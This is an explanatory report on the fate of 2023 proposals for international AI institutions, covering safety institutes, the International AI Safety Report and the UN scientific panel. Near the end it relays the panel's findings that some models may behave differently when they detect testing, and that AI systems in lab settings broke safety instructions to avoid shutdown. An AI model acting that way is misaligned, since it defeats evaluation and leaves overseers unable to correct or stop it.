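# What Became of the International AI Institutions Proposed in 2023

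## The proposals of 2023 and the institutions they copied

In 2023, soon after OpenAI released its chatbot ChatGPT, officials, company leaders and researchers proposed several new international institutions for artificial intelligence (AI). Most were named after older organisations. An "IAEA for AI" would inspect companies and states, as the International Atomic Energy Agency inspects nuclear sites. A "CERN for AI" would be a laboratory that several states fund and run together, like the particle physics centre near Geneva. An "IPCC for AI" would gather experts to assess AI research for governments, as the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change does for climate research. There were also proposals to ban the training of AI models above a certain size worldwide, or to require a licence for it.

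The proposals were aimed mainly at frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. *International Institutions for Advanced AI* (Ho, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) gave the usual case for going beyond national law. People can use AI products from other countries, and an accident or attack can cause damage across borders, so a state that regulates well remains exposed to states that do not. Competition makes this worse, because a government that fears falling behind has a reason to regulate its own companies less strictly.

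### Policy windows

A policy window is a short period in which an event makes governments willing to adopt measures they would otherwise ignore. In *Multiple Streams and Policy Ambiguity*, DeLeo, Zohlnhöfer and Zahariadis trace the term to the political scientist John Kingdon's 1984 book *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies*. Kingdon describes policymaking as three "streams" that mostly develop independently. The problem stream contains the many conditions that people want governments to treat as problems. In the policy stream, specialists work on solutions, sometimes for years and without a particular crisis in mind. The politics stream consists of elections, lobbying and shifts in the public mood. Major change becomes possible when all three streams meet, but they rarely stay together for long.

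Attention moves quickly from one issue to the next, while a workable solution may take years or decades to develop. Cairney (2018) concludes in *Three habits of successful policy entrepreneurs* that by the time policymakers turn to a problem, it is too late to start designing a solution. Anyone who wants to use the moment needs to have a proposal ready that could work in practice and that enough of the people involved could accept.

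Getting a hearing is also different from getting a decision. *From Agenda Setting to Policy Adoption* (Signé, 2026) reviews later research that splits Kingdon's policy window in two. During the "agenda window", a problem and a proposal come together and leaders take notice. During the "decision window", the proposal has to survive vetoes, the balance of party votes and bargaining, and different people are often in charge of it. In one version of this account, the first window produces only commitments to do something, and the measure itself still has to be worked out.

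Kingdon's framework is useful for checking three things when an issue is getting a lot of attention: whether people agree on the problem, whether a solution is ready, and whether those with power have a reason to choose it. It isn't a reliable way to predict what 190 governments will do. Kingdon was writing about the US federal government, and DeLeo and colleagues report a long-standing complaint that scholars use the framework's vocabulary loosely.

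By that standard 2023 counts as a window, though an unusual one. The period that matters runs from ChatGPT's release in November 2022 to the end of 2023. Reuters' *UN chief backs idea of global AI watchdog like nuclear agency* (2023) called ChatGPT the fastest-growing app of all time, and within months AI had gone from a topic for specialist conferences to one for heads of government. A popular product followed by a series of warnings had opened the window, without a disaster. Signé cites Thomas Birkland's research on why some dramatic events change policy and others do not; one factor is whether the causes and harms are clear. In 2023 the gravest harms under discussion lay in the future, and experts publicly disagreed about whether they were real.

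### From the pause letter to Bletchley

*Pause Giant AI Experiments*, an open letter from the Future of Life Institute dated 22 March 2023, called on all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model, for at least six months. If they did not do so quickly, it said, governments should impose a moratorium. More than 31,000 people eventually signed. The letter also urged governments to create several things, including dedicated regulators, tracking of large pools of computing power, and a system of audits. It did not propose an international institution, and its effect was on the problem stream, meaning the issues that policymakers see as needing action.

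The best-known institutional idea appeared two months later, on 22 May, in OpenAI's *Governance of superintelligence* (2023), a short post by three of the company's founders, Sam Altman, Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever. They wrote that the world would probably "eventually need something like an IAEA" for efforts to build superintelligence, meaning systems far beyond human experts. The authority would cover any project above a threshold of capability or computing power. It could inspect systems, require audits, test for compliance with safety standards and restrict deployment. The post also suggests, in one sentence, a joint project set up by major governments and an agreed limit on how fast frontier capability may grow each year. None of these measures would apply to models below the threshold.

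At the end of May several hundred scientists and executives signed a one-sentence statement that put the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. On 12 June António Guterres, the UN Secretary-General, met reporters to launch a policy paper on disinformation. His prepared remarks did not mention an AI agency, according to the United Nations transcript, *Secretary-General Urges Broad Engagement from All Stakeholders*. The idea came up when a reporter asked what the UN would do about AI. Guterres said he would be "favourable" to an agency inspired by the IAEA, which he praised as a solid, knowledge-based institution with some regulatory functions, "even if limited". He said only member states could create such an agency, but promised to appoint advisers, which he could do himself.

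The OpenAI post and the Guterres answer differed considerably, though it is easy to read them as support for the same body. OpenAI's founders wanted an agency that dealt with existential risk and left other matters to individual countries. Guterres said at the same press conference that talk of future catastrophe must not distract from the damage digital technology was already doing, and that fixed rules would soon be out of date because the field was moving so fast. Rishi Sunak, the British prime minister, also backed the idea of a watchdog, according to Reuters, and wanted Britain to become the home of global AI safety regulation.

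The expert papers followed in the summer. Ho and colleagues published theirs in July. The group included staff of Google DeepMind and OpenAI, political scientists from Oxford, Columbia and Stanford, and the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio.

On 26 October Guterres launched the High-level Advisory Body on AI (the Advisory Body), as he had promised in June. In the United Nations' *António Guterres (UN Secretary-General) on launching the Secretary-General's Advisory Body*, he explains the urgency by describing how he watched himself give a speech in flawless Chinese, a language he does not speak. The body had 39 members, who served in a personal capacity. Its co-chairs were Carme Artigas, then Spain's secretary of state for digitalisation and AI, and James Manyika, a senior executive at Google. The members included Mira Murati of OpenAI, Natasha Crampton of Microsoft, and the Chinese academics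 Zeng Yi and Zhang Linghan. Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of the institute behind the pause letter, was also a member, as was Ian Bremmer, a political scientist who had just co-written a proposal for an IPCC-like panel. The body could only make recommendations to the Secretary-General.

A week later, on 1 and 2 November, the British government held its AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park. Twenty-eight countries and the European Union signed the Bletchley Declaration. Getting both the United States and China to sign was the summit's diplomatic achievement. The signatories accepted that frontier AI could do serious, even catastrophic, harm, and they promised to cooperate. They also backed a scientific report on frontier AI under Bengio's leadership and agreed to meet again in South Korea and France. The declaration created no legal duties and founded no organisation.

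### The IAEA, CERN and the IPCC

The IAEA, based in Vienna, promotes the peaceful use of nuclear energy and checks that states are not diverting it to weapons. It carries out these checks, called "safeguards", under agreements with more than 140 states. Under the standard agreement, a state declares its nuclear material, and the agency has the right and the duty to verify that the declaration is correct and complete, as UNIDIR (2020), the UN's disarmament research institute, explains. Inspectors visit sites, install monitoring equipment, take environmental samples and study satellite images. They report suspected violations to the agency's Board of Governors, which is made up of 35 member states. The Board can tell the state to correct the violation, cut off assistance and suspend privileges, according to the training site Nonproliferation eLearning, but sanctions are left to the UN Security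 Council. Member states fund the agency through compulsory and voluntary contributions, and the IAEA put its regular operating budget for 2025 at €435.8 million. In June 2026, the European Union complained in *Board of Governors International Atomic Energy Agency* (2026) that more than half the members still owed their contributions and that the agency had money for operations only until mid-August.

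CERN, the European Organization for Nuclear Research, builds and runs particle accelerators that no European country would have paid for alone. About two dozen member states, nearly all European, fund it in proportion to their national income, and each has one vote on its governing council. Thousands of visiting physicists use its machines while remaining employees of their home universities. Its founding convention excludes military work and requires it to make its results public. CERN has authority only over its own site, staff and equipment. It cannot tell a laboratory in another country what to do, and it has never needed to, because nobody is trying to build a rival collider for profit.

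The IPCC assesses published research and does none of its own. Governments nominate the experts, who volunteer their time, and a small secretariat runs on voluntary contributions from states and UN bodies. Ho and colleagues note that one recent assessment involved 234 scientists from 66 countries and drew on 14,000 papers. Government delegates then approve the summary line by line, though any change they ask for must be consistent with the scientists' underlying report. The panel aims to be "policy-relevant" without being "policy-prescriptive", and it cannot compel anyone to act. Its influence comes from the approval procedure, because a government finds it harder to dispute a statement in a negotiation after accepting it in the summary.

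Of the three institutions, only the IAEA has power over what happens inside a member state, and only because states first signed treaties and agreements granting it that power.

### Two maps of the proposals

By autumn 2023 there were enough proposals to need sorting, and two surveys did most of it. Ho and colleagues started with functions, listing eight jobs that might need doing internationally. Four concern research and the spread of technology: safety research, building expert consensus, developing frontier AI, and giving more people access to it. The other four concern rules, namely setting standards, helping states apply them, monitoring compliance, and controlling inputs such as chips. They then grouped the jobs into four model institutions.

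"International Institutions for Advanced AI" described four possible bodies. A Commission on Frontier AI would follow the model of the IPCC. An Advanced AI Governance Organization would set standards and might monitor compliance, with the IAEA and the International Civil Aviation Organization among its precedents. A Frontier AI Collaborative would buy or build advanced systems and share them, as Gavi, the vaccine alliance, does with vaccines. An AI Safety Project would bring researchers together as CERN does, but only for safety work. The paper expressed doubt that a commission with broad political representation could reach a real scientific consensus, and predicted that AI would advance too quickly for a slow-moving standard-setter to keep up. It left open whether any of the four should be a new organisation or a new task for an existing one.

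The legal scholars Matthijs Maas and José Jaime Villalobos published a second classification later in 2023, in their literature review *International AI Institutions*. They sorted 49 proposals for new AI institutions into seven models and added 35 familiar examples of such institutions and 24 neglected ones. The two classifications are fairly compatible.

| Model in Maas and Villalobos | Older institutions often cited | Nearest body in Ho and colleagues |
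|---|---|---|
| Scientific consensus-building | IPCC | Commission on Frontier AI |
| Political consensus-building and norm-setting | OECD, G7, G20 | None |
| Coordination of policy and regulation | World Trade Organization, International Civil Aviation Organization, IAEA | Advanced AI Governance Organization (standards) |
| Enforcement of standards or restrictions | IAEA | Advanced AI Governance Organization (monitoring) |
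| Stabilisation and emergency response | Financial Stability Board | None |
| International joint research | CERN, the ITER fusion project | AI Safety Project |
| Distribution of benefits and access | Gavi, the IAEA's nuclear fuel bank | Frontier AI Collaborative |

The IAEA appears in three rows. A politician who called for an "IAEA for AI" might have meant a standard-setter, an inspectorate, or a body that gives poorer countries a technology in return for good behaviour, and these would need quite different treaties. "CERN for AI" was similarly ambiguous. Maas and Villalobos found it attached to an open research centre that would speed up AI for everyone's benefit. In the same row they placed a proposal for a single secure facility with a worldwide monopoly on the most advanced work. Their scheme puts worldwide limits and licences under enforcement, since these are rules that some agency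 would have to apply.

Maas and Villalobos described creating new institutions as one of several routes states could take. States could instead regulate at home and let the effects spill over, apply existing international law, or adapt an existing body, meaning an organisation or forum already at work before 2023. Maas and Villalobos thought the climate of 2023 was more favourable to new landmark institutions than that of earlier years. But they warned that proposals built on decades-old analogies tend to underestimate how far states have since come to prefer extending old arrangements over founding new ones, and how often the United States now prefers non-binding agreements to treaties.

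### How ready the proposals were

If Kingdon is right that a solution must exist before attention arrives, the quality of the 2023 proposals matters a great deal. Maas and Villalobos found that most of the proposals they read were vague and did not work out what features an institution would need to do its job.

The most famous proposals were the least detailed. OpenAI's call for an IAEA-like authority takes up one paragraph. It lists powers and suggests that companies, then individual countries, could start applying parts of the scheme before any agency existed. It does not specify which states would belong, who would pay, or what would happen to a company that refused an inspection. Guterres's endorsement was even shorter. Neither was presented as a blueprint, and OpenAI's founders described their post as initial thinking. But these were the proposals that reached prime ministers and newspapers,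 and they gave diplomats too little to negotiate over.

A fair number of other proposals received less publicity. Robert Trager and co-authors proposed an organisation that would certify whole countries, with trade barriers against those that failed. Geoff Mulgan and co-authors listed six activities for a Global AI Observatory, including a database of incidents and an annual report. The open-source group LAION specified at least 100,000 advanced chips for its shared laboratory. A plan by a writer named Gutierrez included a voting rule requiring a supermajority of member states and a board to hear appeals from developers. Most proposals were less specific. The paper by Ho and colleagues, probably the most careful of the group, sets out purposes, precedents and objections, but does not include a budget or a charter.

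Some of the ideas were not new. France and Canada had envisaged an "Intergovernmental Panel on AI" in 2018, before the plan turned into the looser Global Partnership on AI, and one proposal for a treaty on emerging technologies, including AI, dates from 2013. The policy stream had therefore been running for years before ChatGPT, but it had mostly lacked the slow work Cairney describes, in which officials and experts discuss and revise an idea until it is workable and tolerable to those who must agree to it.

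Draft legal text was the rarest feature of these proposals. Maas and Villalobos quote one example, from a proposal by Elias Carayannis and John Draper for a convention on cyberweapons and AI. Each party "undertakes never in any circumstances to develop, produce, stockpile or otherwise acquire or retain" such weapons, including weapons based on artificial superintelligence. The wording comes from the Biological Weapons Convention of 1972. That treaty has no system for verifying that parties comply, and Ho and colleagues cite it as a case where attempts to negotiate one failed. The draft article would also have done little about companies training ever larger models for sale, the problem that OpenAI and the pause letter had raised.

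In 2023 governments were also working on legal texts on AI that were separate from these proposals. The European Union was finishing its AI Act, and the Council of Europe was negotiating a convention on AI and human rights. Both projects had begun before ChatGPT, and neither would create a global inspectorate, laboratory or panel.

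## How to judge whether a proposal was adopted

Few proposals for an international institution lead to a body with the proposed name and powers. The planned Intergovernmental Panel on AI, for instance, became the Global Partnership on AI. Someone who searched a list of organisations for the original name could wrongly conclude that nothing came of the plan.

The word "adopted" needs a definition because it could describe several different cases. A new body may do only one of the jobs its advocates wanted. It may do all of them, but only for countries without frontier developers, while the few countries that have them don't take part. Or it may do what a well-known proposal called for without having been influenced by it, because a ministry had already started on a similar idea for its own reasons.

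### Five questions and five outcomes

The scale that follows is this report's own. No government or scholarly body uses it, and other people could reasonably draw some of the lines elsewhere. It has five questions:

1. Does anyone perform the proposed function internationally? A national agency counts only to the extent that it does the work together with others.
2. Is the arrangement binding, meaning that it creates a duty under international or national law? A promise made at a summit does not.
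3. Do the states that host frontier developers take part? At the end of 2026 that means chiefly the United States and China.
4. Are there staff and money?
5. Is there a documented link between the proposal and the body? A founding text that cites the proposal would be enough, and so would an official's account of where the idea came from.

Each question is answered yes, partly or no. The answers are not added into a total, because a treaty among three small countries could then score the same as a well-funded forum of great powers with no legal force. The first four answers determine the outcome, and the fifth affects only whether the proposal deserves credit for it.

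A lack of legal force counts against an outcome only if the proposal included legal force. The proposals for an IPCC for AI did not include the power to issue orders, so a panel should not be marked down for lacking it.

| Outcome | When it applies |
|---|---|
| Adopted | A body does substantially the whole job, with the proposed legal force, the main frontier states, and staff and money, and it is recognisably the institution proposed |
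| Adopted in part | A body does some of the job, or does all of it without a key state or without adequate resources |
| Adopted under another name | A body meets the standard for "adopted", but under a different title or as an extra task of an existing body |
| Replaced by something weaker | Governments dealt with the same problem by milder means, such as a promise in place of a duty |
| Not adopted | No body does the job internationally, and nothing milder took its place |

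The hardest distinction to draw is between partial adoption and replacement. If a proposal called for international inspectors, an inspectorate that could enter data centres in only ten countries would be partial adoption, because it would still carry out inspections. A forum in which companies reported on their own safety work would be a replacement, however many countries joined it. Scores are given as of early December 2026, because a body can lose its director or its budget within a year.

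### The AI Safety Project and the institutes that governments built

The AI Safety Project, one of four models that Ho and colleagues described in July 2023, is a good test because governments later built something similar but not the same. The project would bring researchers together and give them computing power and access to advanced models, so that they could work on technical ways to reduce the risks of AI. The paper defines safety research broadly, to include evaluating dangerous capabilities and unreliable behaviour, finding training methods that reduce such behaviour, and working out how to deploy systems safely.

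Ho and colleagues warned that AI companies might not give the Project adequate access to their models, and that drawing safety researchers away from those companies might not be worthwhile.

Governments began with national institutes. Britain announced a Foundation Model Taskforce in the spring of 2023 and turned it into the AI Safety Institute that November, at the time of the Bletchley summit. The United States announced its own institute at the summit. It belonged to the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the Commerce Department's agency for measurement and technical standards. The reference page *US AI Safety Institute* dates the appointment of its first director to February 2024 and puts its initial budget at $10 million.

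In November 2024, a year after Bletchley, the institutes formed an international network. Its ten members are Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea, Singapore, the United Kingdom and the United States, according to a UK government press release of December 2025, *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward*. Since the network formed, it and both institutes have changed their names, the American institute twice.

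| Body | First name | Later names |
|---|---|---|
| British institute | AI Safety Institute (November 2023) | AI Security Institute (February 2025) |
| American institute | US AI Safety Institute (November 2023) | Center for AI Standards and Innovation, CAISI (June 2025); Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, CAISSI (by November 2026) |
| Network | International Network of AI Safety Institutes (November 2024) | International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, NAAIMES (December 2025) |

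The first American change came with a new mission. In the U.S. Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick*, Lutnick complained of censorship and regulation "under the guise of national security". The new centre would be industry's main point of contact in the government, test for "demonstrable risks" such as cyberattacks and biological and chemical weapons, and assess the AI systems of rival countries. Abroad, it would guard against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation of American technologies by foreign governments". A March 2026 presentation by NIST (2026) listed the centre's focus areas as the spread of AI through the American economy, an international environment that favours American AI, competition with China, and security.

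The second American change was mostly in vocabulary. The federal government has replaced "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence", a term some experts consider more aspirational than accurate, according to Terrill (2026), *What AI's rebrand to 'super intelligence' means for the Pentagon*. The task list on NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* is almost word for word the same as in 2025, with "SI" in place of "AI".

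The centre was struggling by then. In April 2026 the government hired a director and fired him within days (Associated Press, *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting*, ABC News, 2026). His successor, Chris Fall, resigned in July (Stanciuc, *Head of America's AI safety agency resigns after three months*, 2026). The head of NIST has been acting director since. The administration had reportedly told the centre in June to stop publishing reports on what leading models can do, according to several unnamed people cited in Hsiao's *Trump administration reportedly halts public AI capability reports amid national security push* (2026). By November officials at the centre had been asked to report informally to a White House office, two former officials told the Associated Press.

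The centre still publishes some work. Its website lists an assessment of GLM-5.2, a Chinese model released in June 2026. NIST is also taking comments until February 2027 on the centre's draft guide to measuring "uplift", which is how much an AI system improves what a person can do.

The network changed direction less sharply. *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations*, a post by Britain's AISI, says the network had "re-focused" on the science behind AI evaluation. Britain also became coordinator.

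In July 2026 the members met in Seoul, alongside a large machine learning conference, and completed their first guidance document, NAAIMES's *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026). It is meant for third-party evaluators, the outside organisations that test companies' models. AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) summarises the advice. Evaluators should first decide what a test is for and choose suitable benchmarks, then keep settings and scoring rules consistent so that others can compare the results. A model may perform below its real ability if the tester sets it up badly, so the guidance covers how to improve the set-up over repeated attempts. The last part covers keeping logs and finding bugs.

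Individual members also published shorter pieces. Singapore's institute wrote about testing a whole AI system instead of the model alone. Canada's institute argued for openness about methods, except where details could help someone build a weapon or cheat on the test. The French institute advised evaluators who are short of time or computing power to first ask what decision their results will inform. The network's next subject is AI agents.

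### Scoring the network against the Project

The network performs part of the function that Ho and colleagues proposed. It handles one of the three kinds of research they had in mind, the evaluation of models, and mainly produces agreement on method. Some of the institutes also do research on making models safer, but as national work. The network has no shared laboratory where engineers from different countries could work on the same model with the same computers. Access to models, the first difficulty in the paper, is also still arranged nationally. The American centre gets it through voluntary agreements with developers.

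Membership is not binding on companies, which do not have to submit models for testing. National rules in the United States do not require this either. The White House finalised a framework for testing frontier models in August 2026, but it is voluntary and had not been released, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. The lack of binding force does not lower the outcome, because the Safety Project was a research effort and Ho and colleagues did not ask for it to have power over companies.

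**Frontier states** are partly included, since the United States belongs but China does not. China has people who could take part, such as Zeng Yi, a member of the UN's Advisory Body who works at the Beijing Institute of AI Safety and Governance. He co-led the World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026) with Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh of Cambridge and a colleague from Renmin University.

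The United States is also not a fully committed member. After the San Diego meeting that settled the network's new name, NIST (2026) wrote that its centre would "continue to advocate for U.S. interests" and for high standards of measurement in the discussions. In November 2026 a declaration in Paris recognised that the network could help make evaluations comparable. The Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026) lists the first governments to sign as Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, the Netherlands and Norway. The list does not include the United States or Britain, which coordinates the network.

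The proposal's plan for **staff and money** was partly adopted. The national institutes have both, but in very unequal amounts. ABC News reports that the American centre receives $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's budget. The official accounts of the network's renaming and of the Seoul meeting mention no common fund or research staff, though the purpose of the proposal was to pool these resources.

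**Documented link: no.** None of the official accounts cited above credits the paper by Ho and colleagues.

The proposal counts as "adopted in part", though no documented link connects it to what governments did. Governments now fund much more safety research than they did in early 2023, and ten members coordinate some of it. But most of the proposed pooling has not happened, and China is not taking part.

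### How the verdict depends on the method

Scoring by name alone gives a different answer, which also changes with the date. In November 2024 an observer would have found an International Network of AI Safety Institutes and might have counted it as the Project under another name. Thirteen months later the network had dropped "safety" from its name, and the same observer would have had to record a failure, although the ten members were the same. Names are an equally poor guide to the American institute, whose mission changed with one renaming but hardly at all with the next.

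Scoring by function alone gives "adopted in part", for the reasons above.

A lawyer who looked only at legal force would probably choose "replaced by something weaker", because the network has no treaty committing its members to pay, as CERN and ITER, the paper's two precedents, do. A strict lawyer might even doubt that the network is an international institution. *International AI Institutions*, by Maas and Villalobos, uses a definition broad enough to include it, covering loose task groups and coalitions of states, such as the G7, as well as organisations with a founding document.

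All three verdicts are defensible, and people who argue over whether governments "did anything" after 2023 may be applying different criteria. This report gives function the most weight because the proposals were meant to address a problem, so whether a body deals with that problem matters more than its title. Legal force is decisive for proposals that make no sense without it, such as a ban on training models above a certain size.

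### Two objections to the scale

A vague proposal is easier to satisfy than a precise one, so the scale may favour proposals that were less thought through. The paper by Ho and colleagues says in its summary that the Project's purpose is to increase the scale, resourcing and coordination of safety research. If we judged the Project by that phrase alone, the answer on function would rise from "partly" to "yes", because the phrase describes the institutes and their network rather well. LAION's plan for a shared laboratory with 100,000 chips was much more precise, and the same network would score no better than "replaced by something weaker" against it.

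Two features of the scale reduce the bias between detailed and vague proposals. If a proposal names an older institution but doesn't say what the new body would do, it is scored as proposing the older institution's main function, so an "IAEA for AI" with no stated powers counts as a proposal for inspections. Separate scoring also helps, because even on the loosest reading of the Safety Project, the absence of China and of pooled resources keeps the outcome at "adopted in part". Some bias remains, so a small difference in score between a detailed plan and a slogan should not carry much weight.

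The other objection is that timing does not prove influence. Britain and the United States announced their institutes about four months after Ho and colleagues published in July 2023. But the British institute developed from the Foundation Model Taskforce, which the British government had proposed before the paper appeared. Ho and colleagues themselves mention the Taskforce as a possible start on multilateral safety research. They also mention an American proposal for a Multilateral AI Research Institute. The officials and the researchers were probably responding to the same events, and in some cases talking to the same people.

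For this reason, a "yes" to the fifth question requires documentary evidence of influence, and dates do not count. This strict test will give some proposals less credit than they earned, because a minister's adviser may take an idea from a paper and never mention the source. A "no" therefore means only that the public record does not establish influence.

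## How the scientific panel was adopted

An "IPCC for AI" required less of governments than an inspectorate or a licensing system would have, because they could ignore its findings. By the end of 2026, two bodies filled this role. One grew out of the Bletchley summit and produces the International AI Safety Report. The other is the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (the UN panel), which the UN General Assembly founded in 2025. Yoshua Bengio chairs the report and co-chairs the UN panel.

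### The designs of 2023

In October 2023, two weeks before Bletchley, Mustafa Suleyman and Eric Schmidt called in the *Financial Times* for an International Panel on AI Safety. Suleyman had co-founded DeepMind, and Schmidt had run Google. The Carnegie Endowment, an American think tank, then published a longer version with five more signatories, including Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, and Ian Bremmer of the Advisory Body.

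The panel Suleyman and Schmidt proposed would have regularly assessed what AI models could do, how fast they were improving and what risks they posed. Computer scientists would have run it, rather than diplomats or political appointees. It would have done no research of its own and made no policy proposals, because Suleyman and Schmidt thought either would create conflicts of interest. They also wanted a narrow scope, which would keep the panel cheap.

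The Commission on Frontier AI, which Ho and colleagues had described that July, was broader and more political. Governments would set it up together, and it would study AI's benefits, including its uses in poorer countries, as well as its risks. Ho and colleagues doubted that such a body could reach a consensus and worried that there was too little settled research for it to assess.

### The International AI Safety Report

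Rishi Sunak took up the idea in a speech on 26 October 2023, a few days before his summit. He said that governments should take inspiration from the IPCC and that he would propose a global expert panel to report on the state of AI science. After the summit backed Bengio's report, Britain housed its secretariat in the new AI Safety Institute.

Each edition has come out shortly before an international AI summit. Seventy-five experts contributed to the interim report, published on 17 May 2024 before the Seoul summit. The first full edition, by 96 experts, appeared on 29 January 2025, before the Paris summit. More than 100 experts worked on the second, published on 3 February 2026, two weeks before the New Delhi summit. Because yearly reports had come to seem too infrequent for the pace of change in AI, the team also issued two short updates in the autumn of 2025.

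The report covers what general-purpose AI can do, what risks it creates and what methods exist for managing them. Bengio and a group of writers draft the text, and outside reviewers comment on it. An Expert Advisory Panel, whose members are nominated by more than 30 countries and international organisations, gives technical feedback only. The writers decide what goes in, and the report endorses no particular policy.

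This arrangement is close to what Suleyman and Schmidt had asked for, with a narrow subject and scientists in control. Its weakness is that governments have committed to very little. The United States nominated a member for the first editions but is not on the later list of nominating governments. China, India and the European Union are still on it.

### From the Advisory Body to the General Assembly

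The UN panel took longer to set up, since every member state had a say. Minkara (2026), of the UN's information centre in Washington, calls it the "direct product" of the first recommendation in the Advisory Body's final report, *Governing AI for Humanity* (September 2024). The Advisory Body asked for an annual survey of AI's capabilities, opportunities and risks, a quarterly research digest, and extra reports when new dangers emerged.

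Governments backed the idea within days. On 22 September 2024 the General Assembly adopted the Pact for the Future, a political declaration, and its annex, the Global Digital Compact. The Compact is not binding and covers internet access, data and online safety as well as AI. In it, member states promised to create a scientific panel and an annual UN discussion of AI governance, but left the panel's size, powers and funding to be decided later.

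Spain and Costa Rica led the negotiations on those points. They circulated a first draft in March 2025, and by 17 July it was in its fourth revision (UN, 2025). That revision limited the panel to non-military AI, and the final text kept the limit. The General Assembly adopted resolution 79/325 on 26 August 2025, by consensus according to the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI's *FAQ*.

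The UN General Assembly's *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025) sets the final terms, under which 40 members serve for three years in a personal capacity. The panel must produce one "policy-relevant but non-prescriptive" summary report a year and may add thematic briefs when it sees a need. The final terms leave out the quarterly digests that the Advisory Body had proposed.

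### The vote of February 2026

The Secretary-General opened a public call for candidates in October 2025 and sent the General Assembly a list of 40 names on 4 February 2026. The Assembly was due to appoint them on 12 February. The United States asked for a vote on the list, although nobody had asked for one on the resolution in August 2025.

The General Assembly appointed all 40 panel members by 117 votes to 2, according to *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel* (2026) from the UN's regional information centre, UNRIC. The United States and Paraguay voted against, and Tunisia and Ukraine abstained. The other 72 of the UN's 193 members did not vote.

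The American representative called the panel and the annual discussion "a significant overreach of the UN's mandate and competence". She wanted the UN to concentrate on peace and security, human rights and humanitarian aid rather than "regulate or stifle" technologies that would decide economic and strategic competition. She also objected to the "nontransparent way" the UN had chosen the panel's members, and said Washington would not cede authority over AI to bodies that authoritarian governments might influence, as the Philippine Inquirer reported.

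The objection about regulation does not fit the text of the resolution, under which the panel can't make rules and even its advice has to be non-prescriptive. The American complaint makes more sense as a worry about where an official assessment might lead, because a government that accepts a finding of danger will find it harder to explain doing nothing.

Ukraine's representative supported the panel but had "serious reservations" about the Russian expert, whose links to state institutions, including a state-owned bank, he saw as a possible conflict of interest. Britain also supported the panel and urged its members to agree on and publish procedures for writing reports, using evidence and handling disagreements. China wanted the members to treat help for developing countries as a core issue.

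### How the UN panel works

Anyone could apply, and governments could also nominate people. More than 2,600 candidates came forward. The posts are unpaid, according to the UN's *Open Call for Candidates*. The ITU (the UN's telecommunications agency), UNESCO and the UN's digital office reviewed the candidates together, according to Guterres's *Statement by the Secretary-General upon the appointment of the members*. Guterres then drew up the list. Under the resolution, he had to balance regions and genders, and could choose no more than two people of the same nationality or from the same employer. UN staff were ineligible.

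The panel includes two members each from the United States, China and Germany, according to IISD (2026), a sustainable development think tank. The members elect two co-chairs, one from a developed country and one from a developing country. They chose Bengio, who is Canadian, and Maria Ressa, a Philippine journalist who won the Nobel Peace Prize.

The panel assesses existing research and does no experiments. Its members divide into working groups and may consult outside experts. In the three months after their first meeting in March 2026, they held more than 60 online meetings and a three-day meeting in person. Three people from the United Nations University helped with editing and drafting. To protect the panel's independence, they answer to the panel and not to the UN on questions of content. Staff of UNESCO, the ITU and other UN bodies served as rapporteurs.

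The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026) describes its first report as a "broad consensus" and adds that no member is expected to endorse every point. Once the members are satisfied with the annual report, they publish it and present it at the UN's Global Dialogue on AI Governance. The co-chairs may also appear before the General Assembly up to twice a year to hear governments' views.

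Governments have more say over an IPCC report, since they also agree on its outline and comment on drafts before they approve the summary.

| | International AI Safety Report | UN panel | IPCC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who chooses the experts | The chair | The Secretary-General recommends and the General Assembly appoints | Governments nominate, and an elected bureau of scientists selects |
| Governments' part in the text | Their nominees comment on drafts | None before publication | Delegates approve the summary line by line |
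| Subject | General-purpose AI and its risks | Opportunities, risks and effects of non-military AI | Climate change |
| Usual rhythm | Yearly, with short updates | Yearly, with thematic briefs | Every five to seven years, with special reports |

Governments therefore have influence over who sits on the UN panel but almost none over the final text of its reports. Because delegations don't approve that text, they can't delete findings they dislike, but they can truthfully say they never agreed to them.

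### The report of July 2026

The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI published a preliminary report on 1 July 2026, five days before the Global Dialogue opened in Geneva. Its central warning, as given on the panel's *Preliminary Report* page, is that safeguards cannot keep pace with the growth in what AI can do.

The best score on GPQA Diamond, a set of doctoral-level science questions, rose from 36% in 2023 to about 95%. On FrontierMath, a mathematics test, it rose from 19% in January 2025 to 88% in 2026. As scores approach the maximum, they no longer show which of two very capable models is better. Models may also have memorised the answers, and some may behave differently when they detect that they are being tested. Companies design most of the safety tests for their own models, and government experts mainly see the results that developers choose to share.

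The panel paid particular attention to AI agents, systems that plan and carry out tasks with little supervision. It cited research in which the length of the software tasks that agents could complete doubled every four to seven months. AI systems in laboratory settings had broken safety instructions in order to avoid being shut down, and the panel saw no scientific guarantee that agents would follow instructions once deployed.

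Other findings concern who controls the technology and who benefits from it. In 2025 the United States had 75% of the computing power in the 500 largest known AI clusters and China had 15%. Private companies produced 91% of notable models. AI serves most of the world's roughly 7,000 languages poorly or not at all. In Tigrinya, which millions speak in Eritrea and Ethiopia, machine translation has turned "smallpox" into "syphilis" and "antibiotics" into "insecticides". In India, AI helped screen more than 600,000 people for diabetic eye disease. The screening saved the sight of thousands because a care network was already in place to treat them.

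Where studies conflicted, the panel mostly reported the conflict. Relative employment had fallen by roughly 15% among American workers aged 22 to 25 in occupations exposed to AI, while Danish data showed almost no effect on jobs, hours or wages. The panel took this to suggest that the same technology can have different results under different institutions. It drew no general conclusion about employment or about whether AI would raise productivity across whole economies.

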